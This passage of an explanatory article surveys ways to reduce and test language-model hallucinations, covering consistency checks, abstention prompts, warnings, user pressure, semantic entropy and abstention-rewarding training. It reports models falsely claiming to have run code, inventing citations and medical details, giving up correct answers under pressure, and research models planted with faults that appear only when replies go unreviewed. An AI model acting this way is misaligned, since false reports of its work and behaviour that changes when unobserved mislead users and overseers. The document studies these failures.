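The models did much worse under stricter rules. With a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt included the rule, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of three means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, although answering was worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right. At a penalty of nine, more than a tenth were wrong.

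With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too many questions that they were likely to get wrong, as in the last row of the invented example. By contrast, the small open models in Moon's study hardly reacted to the threshold.

The consistency check works differently. We can estimate its effect on the plain questions from the published scores, because the score without a penalty is the share of right answers and a one-point penalty subtracts the share of wrong ones. The estimates are approximate because the scores are rounded.

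| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 7 right ones. Withholding answers at random would have removed slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Disagreement between two attempts is evidently good evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. The check therefore adds information about the model's uncertainty that a single attempt doesn't reveal, though it adds no facts about the world.

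This requires three calls to the model instead of one. It also lowers accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to show this problem. When the stated rule had no penalty for mistakes, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by one or two percentage points.

The check also misses any mistake a model makes consistently. Two guesses at an unknown librarian's birthday will rarely match, so the check should catch nearly all of these guesses. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every direct question about the *Seinfeld* lie detector test wrong, and two matching wrong answers would pass the check.

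### Asking for "I don't know"

A developer can also ask a model to abstain without giving it any numbers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some leave out essential details. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing the dog's weight. The benchmark has more than 35,000 such questions, plus others that a model should answer.

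With no special instructions, the 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, abstained on 43% to 71% of the questions where they should have. Bigger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1 scored 68% with 405 billion weights and 66% with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues then wrote a system prompt telling models to reply "I don't know" if there was not enough evidence for an answer, and to ask for clarification if a question was vague or made a false assumption. With this prompt, both ordinary models and those trained to reason at length abstained more often. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall significantly.

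Besides moving the threshold, the prompt gave the model facts about itself, including that it had no internet access, could handle only text and had knowledge up to December 2023. These facts matter for some of the questions. For example, OLMo 7B, a small model, agreed to translate an audio file it couldn't hear and then made up a speech about border security. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of such facts from the benefit of the request to abstain.

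High precision on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee that users will see few needless refusals, because precision depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. Suppose a prompt makes a model decline 90% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. If half of the questions are unanswerable, 90% of the refusals are appropriate. If only 5% are unanswerable, as might be true for an ordinary chatbot, 32% of the refusals are appropriate. A developer should therefore test an abstention prompt on questions like those that users ask.

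Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a system prompt can fix the underlying problem, which they describe as an inability to reason about uncertainty. Their examples suggest a slightly different problem. They asked s1.1, a reasoning model, how fast a ladder slides down a wall, without giving the ladder's length. The model identified the length as missing, tried several lengths, and then chose one of the multiple-choice answers anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models can recognize internally, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to abstain when it isn't. A prompt that makes abstaining acceptable could help in such cases, but it can't help when the model doesn't detect that anything is missing.

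### Warning about false details

A warning in the prompt can also make a model less likely to accept a falsehood from the user. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 medical case descriptions, each with one made-up detail. These details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). A response counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the made-up detail. For instance, one chatbot described the nonexistent Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

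The team tested six models with ordinary settings, with a warning prompt and with the temperature at zero. The warning cut the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six, improved from 53% to 23%, which implies that the average for the other five fell only from about 69% to 48%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, perhaps because the most probable reply is the one that accepts the false detail.

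*New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) later found that a warning prompt had a much larger effect on a newer model. GPT-5 went along with a made-up detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had, and the warning reduced that rate to 7.67%.

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
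| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o without a warning but much better with one. GPT-5 may be better at following instructions, or better at recognising a fake test once warned. A hospital that compared the two models without a warning could have chosen the wrong one.

The warning gives the model a little information, that the case may contain a mistake. It probably also raises the amount of evidence the model needs before it accepts an unfamiliar term. The hallucination rates don't show how much each effect contributes to the improvement, because they count only responses to fake details. A model that doubted every unusual test would get a perfect score, but it would annoy a doctor who had ordered a rare, real one. A fair evaluation would include rare, real diseases as well as invented ones, and count how often the model wrongly rejects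 the real ones.

### Supplying the missing data

Engineers at Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, had a chatbot that interpreted abbreviations such as MAT (mixed air temperature) inconsistently and sometimes wrote diagnoses about the wrong part of a system. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of improving its output without changing the model, GPT-5.

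Each method was run 100 times on one fixed task. In each run, GPT-5 also produced an ordinary response and then judged whether the new method's response was better.

| Method | Judged better, out of 100 | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Add structured data about the equipment | 100 | Adds information |
| Give each of four calls a single task | 80 | Divides the work |
| Add a glossary of abbreviations | 77 | Adds information |
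| Repeat until two responses in a row are similar | 75 | Selects for stability |
| Extract facts first, then write from them | 34 | Divides the work |

The perfect score for equipment data fits the threshold model, because supplying facts can raise the chance of a right answer on questions where the language model would otherwise have to guess. A glossary similarly removes the need to guess what MAT means. But the figures are much weaker evidence than they look. A hundred runs of one task show how much the output varies by chance, but they don't show whether the method would work on other tasks. The methods were also tested on different tasks and against different baselines, so we can't conclude that dividing up the work is better than a glossary.

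The larger problem is that GPT-5 judged its own responses by comparing them with one another. A response with more equipment data could easily look better whether or not it was correct. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that better verdicts don't necessarily mean more accurate output, and describe their results as directional signals for their own systems. A stronger study would have an engineer check each claim against the actual equipment.

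The method that extracted facts before writing lost most of its comparisons. Splitting a task can lose information because the second step receives only what the first step extracted. Freeman and colleagues revised the method, and it then won eight of ten trials. Ten trials are too few to establish much, since the true win rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

Repeating a task until two responses are similar resembles the consistency check on SimpleQA. That check was useful because the system withheld its answer when responses disagreed. The repeating system instead stops after five attempts and returns the last response, even if no two in a row were similar. It would probably return its fifth guess if asked for the librarian's birthday.

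Even when accuracy improves, a long document can still contain many errors. If each item in a ten-item checklist has a 90% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the whole list has a 35% chance of being correct. Raising each item's chance to 95% raises the list's to 60%. Real mistakes often come in groups, as when a model misreads MAT at the start and gets every later step wrong, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

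### Expert roles

Many guides recommend telling a model that it is an expert. *Principled Personas* (2025) generates these expert roles at three levels of detail. For a question about what happens if you wake a sleepwalker, the roles are "You are an expert in human health", "You are an expert in sleep disorders" and "You are an expert in somnambulism", none of which contains a fact about sleepwalkers.

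Researchers at the Wharton School tested whether telling six models to act as experts made them more accurate on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Accuracy did not consistently improve, and some results got worse, according to Penn Today. The study was the fourth of Wharton's Prompting Science Reports. Co-author Lennart Meincke says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people expected roles to help a lot when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

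Other studies have had mixed results. *mimeo* (2026), a paper about giving AI agents written accounts of how experts think, summarises several of them:

- A study of 162 roles and four families of models found no reliable gain in accuracy.
- Across nine models and 27 tasks, expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference.
- On 1,140 open-ended questions, 38 expert roles made answers read as more expert but less clear.

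In the study of open-ended questions, giving the model a role worked best for requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology. Plain prompts did better on technology, science, finance and law. Someone who wants advice may care about how the model phrases it, but a question about a statute usually has a right answer, which a role doesn't supply.

Roles therefore mostly change the tone, although they can sometimes add information about the question. If several organisations used the initials PGGB, "You are a geneticist" would make clear which one the user means. Saying that the question is about genetics would work just as well.

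A change of tone can mislead anyone who judges prompts by how good the answers sound. *mimeo* describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 preferred answers written under a "distinguished expert" identity to ordinary ones, but that doesn't show that the answers were more accurate. *mimeo* also cites work in which expert roles made answers less accurate, even though the answers were judged to be closer to what people wanted. The different frames around impossible coding requests suggest that wording that seems irrelevant may still affect errors, so a developer can't assume that a role is harmless.

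### Step-by-step requests

There is better evidence that asking for step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy, at least on problems with several steps. Freeman and colleagues cite an influential study by Wei and colleagues, which found that it greatly reduced errors on such tasks. The request gives the model no new facts, so it can help with a calculation but not with a birthday the model hasn't learned.

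Many current models already write out reasoning before they answer, so an explicit request has less to add. More reasoning can also make a model less willing to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from:

| Starting model → reasoning model | Abstained when it should, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% | 46% |
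| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 | 71% | 43% |

Both reasoning models had higher average accuracy on answerable questions than the models they came from. The drop in abstention comes from training, so we can't infer from it how asking an ordinary model to reason step by step would affect abstention. But Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, without changing its weights. More reasoning generally improved accuracy on solvable problems, while abstention on unsolvable ones did not improve or got worse.

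They suspect that training rewarded the model for giving definite answers. That would explain its reply to a maths question with all its context removed, "How many bolts in total does it take?" The model treated the question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. OpenAI's o1 showed no such clear pattern. On science questions with missing context, it abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

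A user who asks for step-by-step reasoning could also ask the model to check first whether it has all the information it needs, and to say so instead of answering if it doesn't. These experiments didn't test the two requests together.

### Prompts that make matters worse

A prompt can lower the threshold as easily as raise it. In the SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues also told models that there was no penalty for mistakes and that they should make their best guess. This had a dramatic effect on GPT-5-mini:

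| Share of questions | Question alone | Told to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 21.8% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 1.5% |

With the instruction, GPT-5-mini gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, compared with more than four in ten of the answers it gave without the instruction. GPT-5-mini had therefore been quite good at choosing which questions to skip, and the instruction removed that advantage. The older o4-mini barely changed because it already answered nearly every question.

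Few users would write out a scoring rule, but "just give me your best guess" or "don't tell me you can't answer" might have a similar effect. Such a request is reasonable when a wrong answer does no harm, as in a pub quiz. It is dangerous in a system prompt for a medical chatbot, where it would affect every patient who asks a question.

False premises cause a different problem, because they add wrong information. Kirichenko and colleagues asked OLMo 7B when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, and it replied that he began the book in 1938 and finished it in 1939. The question named the wrong author, and the model made up dates to fit. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a study in which models such as GPT-4 also went along with illogical medical requests, despite having the information to challenge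 them.

Confident wording can make a model more likely to accept a false premise. In HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai, who also worked on the studies of made-up medical details, says that current systems can treat confident medical language as true by default. A false recommendation in a discharge note could therefore end up in a model's summary. A neutral question such as "Does this treatment suit the patient?" is safer than "Explain why this treatment suits the patient," which assumes that it does.

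Users can also talk a model out of a right answer. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reports results from EchoBench, a test in which a confident user asks a model to confirm a wrong reading of a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Some medical models did so in over 95%, partly because they were generally poor at following instructions.

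Pressure worked best when users claimed to be senior doctors. A doctor's opinion is evidence, so a model shouldn't ignore it. But the image had not changed, and a model that defers to anyone who claims authority can't help catch a senior doctor's mistake. A user who wants a second opinion should therefore ask for it before giving their own.

Asking for a short answer may also encourage false ones by leaving no room for an objection. If someone asks when Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer* and wants only a year, the model can't follow the format and also explain that Mark Twain wrote it. The birthday prompt that Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 also asked for just a day and month. The model answered incorrectly, but it's unclear whether the format contributed, because the model might have guessed in a full sentence too.

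In a study of six models, Omar and colleagues found that short case descriptions produced slightly more hallucinations than long ones, but this finding is about the length of the question, not the answer. A user who needs a short reply can at least let the model abstain just as briefly, by asking for "a year, or 'unknown'".

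## Has the tendency gone, or only the visible failure?

After a developer adds a line to a system prompt, the model may start giving good answers to questions it used to fail. The line may have made the model less likely to fail in general, or it may work only on those questions. The good answers look the same in both cases, so the developer has to test the prompt under conditions it wasn't written for.

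### Prompts written for known failures

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude website and apps, so anyone can see some of the faults it has tried to fix this way. Anthropic's *System Prompts* shows that the 22 October 2024 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 included an instruction about familiar puzzles that was not in the 9 September prompt. Anthropic told the model to write out the constraints in the user's message, and acknowledged in the prompt that Claude can overlook small changes to well-known puzzles. In the prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, Anthropic made the instruction stricter, telling the model to quote every constraint of a classic puzzle word for word before going on.

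This instruction is sensible because a model that has just copied out "the bat costs $1" is probably less likely to give the answer to the original bat-and-ball puzzle. But it only helps if the model recognises the text as a classic puzzle. It doesn't cover a contract with one unusual change to a standard clause, or a sitcom plot in which the wrong character takes the lie detector test.

*Claude's System Prompt* (2025) describes such lines as hotfixes for well-known "gotchas". A follow-up, *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025), found that the hotfixes for Sonnet 3.7 were gone from the Claude 4 prompt, and that the new model could count the Rs in "strawberry" without them. It infers that Anthropic almost certainly fixed these faults in post-training. That is plausible, but "strawberry" is a poor test because it is the most famous example of the problem. A model could have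 learned that one answer without getting better at counting letters.

The programmer Simon Willison says we can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before someone told it not to. The model may do them again without the prompt. Anthropic notes that its updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A company that built a chatbot on Sonnet 3.7 got the same weights without the line about puzzles, unless it wrote one itself.

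Some prompt lines add a warning but leave the failure in place. Sonnet 3.7's prompt told the model to end answers about very obscure topics with a reminder that it may hallucinate. It described these topics as the kind of information unlikely to appear more than once or twice on the internet, which is close to the singletons in the theorem by Kalai and colleagues. The reminder is useful, but it doesn't stop the model from making up a birthday.

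A prompt can also look good because a developer picked it from many. Suppose a developer tries 20 wordings on the same 20 questions, and every wording has a true failure rate of 30%. If the results are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one wording fails on three questions or fewer. The developer chooses that wording and reports a failure rate of 15% or less, but it will still fail 30% of the time for users. Testing it on new questions would probably reveal the mistake.

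### How many clean runs are enough?

Testing on new questions doesn't help much if there are too few of them. If a model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So by the usual 95% standard, 300 clean runs rule out only failure rates of about 1% or more. A rate just below that would still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million uses.

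| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

For more than about 20 runs, 3/n approximates the second column well. The first row applies to a user who rewrites a prompt, sees one good answer and moves on.

These figures assume that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. Running a single question 300 times reveals very little about how the model handles any other. Comparing two prompts takes even more runs. A developer needs about 2,300 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting that the new one has cut the failure rate from 2% to 1%.

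Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a given behaviour, find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and extrapolate that trend. Their examples include help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, so we don't know how well the method would forecast hallucinations.

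### Errors that change form

Even a large test can miss a failure if it only looks for the old kind. Suppose a chatbot often invents sources, and its developer adds the line "Cite only real publications." The figures here are invented:

| Per 100 citations | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Real source that supports the claim | 60 | 62 |
| Real source that doesn't support it | 10 | 36 |
| Invented source | 30 | 2 |

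The number of claims without proper support has barely changed, from 40 to 38, but the remaining errors are harder to catch. A program that checks only whether sources exist would show failures dropping from 30 to 2.

Real cases are usually less extreme. In HalluHard, for example, web search reduced both kinds of error for Claude Opus 4.5, though not equally. The prompt for Sonnet 3.7 told the model not to cite particular works on niche topics. This instruction should prevent invented titles, but the model can still make the same false claim without a citation, which leaves the reader with less to check.

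### Failures that return in conversation

Many tests put each question in a new conversation, but real users argue and sometimes insist on things that are false. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) studied what happens when users then take back a false claim. In one example, a model correctly answers that toads are technically frogs, but gives in when the user insists that they are different species. The user then asks it to ignore all that and answer from factual knowledge, but the model repeats the wrong answer.

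Shnaidman ran scripted conversations like this with seven open models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights, using 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests. The main measure was

Δ = p(w | after the repair) − p(w | without any pressure),

where w is the wrong answer that the user argued for. On the harder test, Mistral 7B gave w a probability of 9% without pressure, 92% under pressure and 75% after the user asked it to reset. Qwen2.5 7B did much better on a test of common misconceptions, where the probability went from 10% to 93% and back to 11%.

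The next table shows how often different repairs worked across the 14 combinations of model and test. A combination counted as recovered only if accuracy, Δ and three other measures all returned to near their original values.

| Repair | Combinations recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| The user admits being wrong | 2 |
| A system message warns about the pressure | 2 |
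| The model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A factual restatement of the task replaces it | 12 |
| The program deletes the conversation | 14 |

Adding an instruction rarely worked, while removing the false claims usually did. The standard was strict, though, so most models did not just keep repeating the user's answer. After a request to reset, they chose the user's answer 41% of the time. Adding reliable evidence raised accuracy from 37% to 93%, even with the whole argument still in the prompt. But Shnaidman took that evidence from the tests' answers, so ordinary retrieval would probably do worse.

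Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, used only facts that a model had already produced correctly under two different wordings. They pressed the model until it accepted a false answer, saved the conversation and tried several continuations from that point. In 46 such cases, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer 16 times when the prompt kept the whole conversation and 42 times when it kept only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The model could produce the fact all along, but whether it did depended largely on what came before the question. The differences were not statistically significant for a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, so the effect has not been shown to hold generally.

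In a separate experiment, the wording of the pressure changed how often each of the three models accepted the false answer. Compared with a standard one-message script, twelve alternatives lowered that rate by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.5 4B, the rates for individual scripts ranged from 22 points below the standard to 8 points above it. Spreading the pressure over several messages, instead of putting it all in the last one, raised that model's rate by 27 points. A developer who tests a prompt against one hostile message could easily underestimate the problem.

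The study has weaker evidence about the wording of the question. Qwen 3.5 4B recovered the right answer in 93% of cases when asked soon afterwards, but in only 65% when asked in new words after five neutral exchanges, a comparison that changes the delay as well as the wording. A follow-up with Llama 3.2 3B separated the two and found no significant effect of wording. The *Seinfeld* tests are better evidence that wording can matter, since Claude Opus 4.8 made far more errors when the question was asked in a hasty message.

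Dutta and colleagues also tried an automatic repair. When a model changed its answer, a program asked it the question again in two new conversations and kept the result only if the two answers agreed. This cut persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none, which would have looked like a success to a developer who counted nothing else. But the new conversations also left out the user's evidence, and when users made genuine corrections, right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none.

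### A fault that slight training brings out

A test made of prompts can only find failures that those prompts trigger. Llama 3.1 70B's copy of *Harry Potter*, for example, does not appear in its output until someone supplies the opening words. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues instead train a model slightly towards a fault and measure how readily the model learns it.

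One experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights. Chowdhury and colleagues had already run a huge automated search for prompts that make this model misbehave. They found some that led it to claim it had run code when it hadn't. They found none that made it lash out at the user, after about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs, after about 920,000. Kane and colleagues therefore knew which fault their method ought to pick out. They tested all three behaviours in the same way:

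1. They collected 500 blatant examples of the behaviour, written by other language models.
2. They attached an adapter to the model, which is a small set of extra weights that training can adjust while the original weights stay fixed.
3. They trained a random share of the adapter's weights for 100 steps, or about three passes through the examples.
4. Every ten steps, they gave the model 50 new prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.
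5. They divided the final score by the score the model reached when they trained the whole adapter.

Before training, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on each of the three behaviours. The ratios below are the partly trained model's score divided by the fully trained model's score, not failure rates. With 5% of the adapter trained, the ratio was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending drugs. Outbursts first appeared with 10% of the adapter trained, at a ratio of 0.24, and drug recommendations with 15%, at 0.11.

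The three behaviours looked equally absent at the start, but the model was evidently much closer to one of them, making false claims about running code. We would expect this if it already had a tendency to make such claims that ordinary prompts seldom trigger. The earlier search supports this reading, because it found prompts that trigger the behaviour without any training. The low starting score was also weak evidence of safety, since even 50 clean answers are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

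The result may also have occurred because false claims about running code are easier for any model to learn. They read much like an ordinary helpful reply, while developers probably train models hard against abuse and drug advice. To rule this out, Kane and colleagues would have needed to repeat the test on a similar model that doesn't make such claims. The training examples also came from different models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the ones about code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the others.

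Other experiments in the study have the control that this one lacks. The researchers planted a fault in each of five small models, and each model showed its fault only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. For each model, they also made a twin without the fault. They could not tell the models from their twins using ten kinds of attack prompt, but they could for all five faults by training 5% of the weights.

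The team also tested seven models in which other researchers had planted faults. One had a hidden tendency to invent citations, and it learned to credit papers to the wrong authors more readily than the ordinary model it came from. This suggests that a tendency can extend to related errors, although a planted fault may behave differently from one that arose by itself.

A positive result doesn't show how often users will see the fault or which prompts will trigger it. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a real fault. Misses are possible, because one of the five small models had a hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished but was slow to learn that behaviour. A tester also needs examples of the fault and a way to train the model. Since a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the method seems better suited to comparing two versions of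 a model than two prompts.

### Is the prompt or the model to blame?

Anh-Hoang and colleagues propose a way to split the blame for hallucinations. They calculate two scores:

- Prompt sensitivity is how far one model's hallucination rates under different prompts lie from their average.
- Model variability is how far the rates of different models under one prompt lie from their average.

They attribute hallucinations to the prompt if only prompt sensitivity is high, to the model if only model variability is high, and to both if both measures are high. If both are low, they treat the hallucinations as unclassified noise. "High" means above the median of the five open models they tested.

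Varying prompts and models separately is a good idea, but these scores measure how much the rates vary, not how high they are. If every model made up a birthday for the librarian under every prompt, both scores would be zero and the scheme would classify the failure as noise. Yet a failure that persists under every prompt is about the clearest sign of a tendency we could have.

The published results have problems too. Mistral 7B scored 0.078 for prompt sensitivity and 0.053 for model variability, below the cutoffs of 0.079 and 0.057, so its hallucinations should count as noise, but the paper labels them as mixed. The paper also reports hallucination rates for GPT-4, but states in its list of limitations that the experiments did not include GPT-4. Because the cutoffs are medians, adding a sixth model could change the label of one of the other five even if that model's behavior stayed the same.

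Even better data couldn't tell us what share of an output is due to the weights and what share to the prompt, because every output depends on both together, as the area of a rectangle depends on its length and width. We can measure how much the area grows if we make the rectangle wider, but it makes no sense to ask what share of the area is due to the width. Similarly, a developer can measure how much a new prompt reduces hallucinations for a particular model and set of questions, which is usually more useful to know.

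### How to test a fix

A test of whether a new prompt has done more than hide a known failure could go like this:

1. Set aside new questions before rewriting the prompt, and don't look at the results on them until the wording is final.
2. Write several versions of each question, including short, badly typed and misleading ones.
3. Run each version many times with the same settings as the finished product.
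4. Ask some of the questions late in long conversations, where hallucination rates often rise, and include conversations in which the user has insisted on something false.
5. Count every kind of error, as well as refusals of questions that the model could have answered.
6. Run the old prompt on the same questions, and compare the two prompts at equal answer rates.

The last step checks whether the new prompt has only made the model skip more questions. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions under the old prompt and gets 27 wrong, while under the new one it answers 60 and gets 12 wrong. The share of answers that are wrong has fallen from 30% to 20%. To see why, the tester ranks the 90 old answers by some measure of confidence and keeps the top 60. If 12 of those are also wrong, the old prompt with a higher confidence threshold for answering would have worked just as well. If 20 are wrong,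 the new prompt has improved either the answers or the choice of which questions to answer.

Semantic entropy is one way to rank the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It extends the idea behind the consistency check on SimpleQA:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, say ten, with random sampling switched on.
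2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Estimate the probability pᵢ of each group. The simplest estimate is the group's share of the answers.
4. Calculate −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. A high result means that the answers disagree.

| Ten answers about a birthday | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All give 7 November, in various wordings | 0 |
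| Eight give 7 November and two give 8 November | 0.50 |
| All give different dates | 2.30 |

The grouping matters because a model may give the same answer as "7 November", "November 7th" and "She was born on 7 November". If we treated these as three different answers, we would conclude that the model was unsure of Marie Curie's birthday.

Like the consistency check, semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes every time. A prompt can also lower the score to zero without improving anything, by making the model reply "I don't know" ten times out of ten. The tester should also tell the model to give its best guess. If the guesses are as scattered as before, the prompt has changed when the model answers but not what it can recall.

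### When the prompt is part of the product

A developer might object that much of this testing is irrelevant, because people using a hospital's chatbot never use the model without its system prompt. *Claude's System Prompt* argues that a chatbot is much more than its model, and describes a version of Claude's full prompt that had 16,739 words, nearly 80% of them about tools such as web search. If the system prompt is s, the failure rate that users experience is the sum over their messages x of μ(x) · P_θ(failure | s, x), where μ(x) is the relative frequency of message x. If that rate is low enough, it may not matter what the same weights would do under another prompt.

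For a finished product with steady use, this objection is largely right, because false answers harm users and the underlying tendency alone does not. A developer who has measured a low failure rate on a large, representative sample of real conversations has better evidence about that product than any test of the bare model could provide.

But the measurement holds only while s, θ and μ stay roughly the same. The hospital may open its chatbot to patients as well as doctors, or a developer may delete an old line because nobody remembers what it was for. The model's supplier may replace it with a version on which the line works less well. People who build their own products on the model start with a different s. In all these cases, knowing how the model behaves under many prompts helps predict a failure rate that nobody has measured.

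The failure rate in use is also hard to measure, because users complain only about mistakes they notice, and few would notice that a librarian's birthday was wrong. A company that relies on this rate has to check a random sample of real replies against the facts, and repeat the check whenever the prompt, the model or the users change.

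## What reduces the tendency itself?

Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write brief reviews of research and checked whether the works it cited existed. They found that 55% of the references were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invent references when given the same prompts. The prompts had not changed, so the improvement came from the models.

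Invented references were one of 50 widely cited findings that Queen and Zou tested again. They repeated each original experiment on 20 models, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with a model's release date, and calculated

e = (effect on the trend line at the end of September 2026) / (effect in the original paper).

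A finding counts as expired if e is 0.2 or less. Of the findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted and 3 (6%) had strengthened. The expired findings include giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Hallucinations in niche subjects and invented software packages had only weakened. One of the three effects that strengthened was praise that follows the user's preference.

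A finding can count as "expired" while models still fail often. For invented references, the cutoff is a fifth of 55%, or 11%, so models could still invent about one reference in nine. The newest models did much better, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the leading ones as at or close to zero. But a trend line can fall below the cutoff while some models still show a strong effect. The old prompts were also public, so they may be in newer models' training data. New prompts of the same kind would be a stricter test.

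The result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' estimate that papers from 2025 contain almost 147,000 invented references, because people wrote those papers with older models. The result also concerns only whether a cited work exists, while the more common problem in HalluHard was a real source that didn't support the claim.

We can't tell from Queen and Zou's comparison which changes to the models helped, because developers change the data, size and training methods together. We need experiments that change one thing at a time to find out.

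### Rewarding abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two small open models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A second language model marks them, and each answer gets its reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
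4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one "I don't know". A simpler reward, +1 for right and −1 for everything else, gives both of them −1, so the model learns nothing from the question. TruthRL's reward gives "I don't know" 0 instead. That is above the group's average of −0.5, so training favours it. If the group instead has two right answers and one "I don't know", the average is 0.67 and training discourages abstention. The same reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model can't answer and discourages it on questions it can.

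Wei and colleagues trained the models on one set of questions, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three others. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B, per 100 questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without documents* | | | |
| None, only a prompt | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| +1 for right, −1 for everything else | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
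| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| *With retrieved documents* | | | |
| None, only a prompt | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 |
| +1 for right, −1 for everything else | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

When the model had no documents to consult, TruthRL removed about 33 wrong answers per 100 questions and only one right answer. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 13 right ones. The share of the model's answers that were right rose from 38% to 60%.

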